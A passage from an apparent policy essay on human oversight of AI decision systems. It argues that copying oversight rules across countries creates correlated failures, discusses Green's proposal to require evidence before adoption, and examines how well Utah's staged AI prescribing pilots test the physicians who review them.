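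Copying changes the chance that every country's safeguard fails at once. Suppose four countries each have an oversight arrangement with a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the designs fail independently, all four fail 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If three countries copied the fourth, and the copies fail whenever the original does, all four fail 30 per cent of the time. The average number of failures is 1.2 either way. The chance of at least one failure is much higher with independent designs (76 per cent against 30), but there is then usually a working arrangement elsewhere that the country with the failed safeguard can compare with its own and might adopt.

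Rules that are worded differently can still fail together. An approval step, a stop button and a right of appeal all depend on a person noticing something wrong. If a shared weakness, such as automation bias, has a 20 per cent chance of defeating all four designs at once, they will all fail at least 20 per cent of the time. Protecting against this requires a safeguard that does not depend on a reviewer's attention, such as testing the system before use or banning it for certain purposes.

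Bank regulators have already seen a shared rule go wrong in many countries at once. The Basel Accords set international standards for how much capital banks must hold as a cushion against losses. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that the accords made it advantageous for banks to hold securities backed by bundles of loans, including American mortgages. The same incentive applied worldwide, so both American and foreign banks bought these securities. In January 2007, about $1.2 trillion was outstanding in one kind of short-term debt that financed such assets, and almost half of the institutions sponsoring it were outside the United States. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped lending and the panic spread around the world.

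Romano's second objection is that uniform rules are slow to change. Financial firms keep inventing products, so a rule that worked when regulators wrote it can become harmful. Revising a global standard, however, requires the agreement of many countries. She argues that the benefits of variety could well outweigh its drawbacks, though she does not claim it would prevent all crises. A similar earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes a way to allow variety and experiments within the Basel system.

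The comparison with human oversight is imperfect. Banks lend to one another, so one bank's losses can bring down the next, but a careless reviewer in Milan does not harm a claimant in Ohio. Basel also rewarded banks for buying a particular asset, and no oversight rule pushes firms so directly towards the same mistake. The parallel is closest when many agencies buy the same product. If one company designs a review screen to satisfy Article 14 and sells it in thirty countries, a layout that hides the system's uncertainty will mislead reviewers in all thirty. Romano's point about slow revision applies almost unchanged, since AI systems are changing faster than the bodies that write standards for them.

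Copying may make a rule politically stronger. Companies invest in complying with it, trading partners expect it, and any official who wants to remove it has to explain why the country should differ from the others. The American federal duty outlasted a change of president partly because officials edited the existing text. But bad rules can last for the same reasons. Political pressure on the original rule can also weaken its copies. A country that adopted an oversight duty to match the EU's has less reason to enforce it now that the EU has postponed its own.

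### The case for copying

Copying is often the sensible choice for a single government. Suppose a small ministry working alone would choose the right rule 55 per cent of the time, while a larger neighbour with more staff would choose it 70 per cent of the time. The ministry does better to copy, and it can spend the money it saves on training reviewers. But other countries are worse off, because they now have one judgement to learn from when they might have had two.

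Common rules also make it easier to comply across borders, so smaller firms that could not afford twenty versions of their records and manuals can still compete. Copying can also spread a good rule quickly, as it did with smoking restrictions in some American cities.

Uniformity can even help researchers. If ten agencies use the same review procedure, researchers can pool the results and find rare but serious errors sooner than they would from any one agency's records. This conflicts with Romano's argument for variety, but a group of countries could get much of the benefit of both by using three or four designs, each in several places.

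Officials should not avoid one another to preserve their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that deliberation and education may be crucial to how well a group decides once Condorcet's theorem allows for common causes. Under the original theorem, deliberation looks unnecessary or even dangerous, because large groups are supposedly infallible without it and talking may make votes less independent. Regulators who meet to compare reviewers' error rates can improve all their judgements, even if they leave agreeing more than before, but they are unlikely to do so if they only exchange draft clauses.

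### Evidence before adoption

The most direct remedy is to require evidence before anyone relies on an overseer. Green proposes this for government agencies and calls it "institutional oversight". An agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions would first have to justify doing so in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification.

The written justification would first address whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, because greater accuracy would not fix what is wrong with them. For the rest, he asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision can rely mostly on the algorithm if it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests, while people should decide alone if the decision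 needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Green would also leave mixed cases to people unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that planned to have staff oversee an algorithm would then have to show that they could do it. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory tests on laypeople to find problems and try out remedies. They would then test the most promising arrangement on the professionals who would use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if those tests went well, and it would have to keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group. Green wrote in 2022 that none of the policies he had studied required testing people and algorithms together before deployment.

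For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on how they would use and govern the technology, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for regulations, publishing a proposal, taking comments and responding to them.

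Green also wants to change who takes the blame. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Under Green's proposal, the people who chose such a system would have to defend that choice before anyone used it.

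The proposal would address the problem of copying well, because every adopting agency would have to produce its own information. But while an agency runs its tests, people go on receiving decisions from unaided officials, who may be slower or more biased than officials using AI would be. A laboratory test can also miss what makes oversight work, such as the access to callers and original records that helped the hotline staff in Allegheny County. Public approval is a good check on legitimacy, but it doesn't reliably show whether a procedure is accurate. The respondents who defended human review in Britain's consultation would probably have approved a review procedure that caught no errors if they hadn't been told about the failure. The approval stage therefore depends on the quality of the tests that come before it.

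Green's list of promising ideas shows what deliberate variety might look like. Reviewers could record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. An agency could require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Or the software could help staff examine a case without recommending an outcome. If three states each tried one of these and added cases with known errors to the queue without telling reviewers which ones, they could find out which idea worked best. Each state would need roughly 400 planted errors to distinguish reliably between reviewers who catch half of them and reviewers who catch 60 per cent. A busy benefits office could manage that within a year.

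### Utah's prescribing trial

Utah is running something close to this kind of trial, although it is mainly testing the machine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited period and watch what happens. In October 2026 it let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review. Details of the stages appear in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

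| Stage | Patients | Physician's job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | No number given | Review a sample each week |

The pilot runs until 5 October 2027. It covers only adults, excludes severe acne, and limits the AI to creams and other skin treatments approved in advance. If something goes wrong, the consequences should usually be mild, so acne is a sensible place to start.

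Most oversight rules fix the amount of human involvement when legislators know least about the system. Utah starts with close review and loosens it as it gains experience. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state stresses that it is not endorsing the technology. The agreement requires the company to report data, allows validation by outside auditors, and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs. The office uses what it learns to recommend changes to state law, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Few governments that have adopted oversight rules learn in this strict sense.

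It is less certain how much Utah will learn about human reviewers, because the first stage includes few patients. A system that makes a serious mistake with three patients in 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that stage without one. The first two stages together include 600 patients, enough for about a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one error if the system makes them with one patient in 200, provided that the physicians notice the errors.

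That proviso is the main weakness. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, but that rate alone does not show that reviewers catch errors. To interpret it, Utah would need to know how often two physicians agree when neither has seen the AI's suggestion. It could find out by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice. It could also plant known errors, which would be safe in the first stage if somebody intercepted any that the physician approved.

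The order of the stages also limits the conclusions. If the second stage goes worse than the first, the cause might be the looser review, a different mix of patients or a change to the software. Assigning patients at random to advance or retrospective review would separate these explanations, but it would expose some patients to looser review earlier.

In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. About three months after the pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but the pilot was still in its first phase and there was no robust evidence yet of benefits. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. This analysis is useful, but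 it misses every case in which the AI and the physician made the same mistake, which is what automation bias would produce.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan and that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Physicians may well be good at checking routine renewals, but the officials were relying on a safeguard whose value a trial ought to measure.

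Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged design itself because human review goes from continuous to occasional. The strength of this objection depends on how many errors continuous review catches. If it catches almost none, patients lose little when it ends, and the physicians' time would do more good elsewhere. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. A federal regulator could therefore end the experiment before it produced much data.

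Other states are adopting the format. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created similar programmes, and that a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. Copying a trial does less harm to the evidence than copying a rule, because each state that runs a trial gets its own results. The results would be most useful if the states varied the reviewer's job. Arizona, for example, could test the same acne software with physicians who choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.
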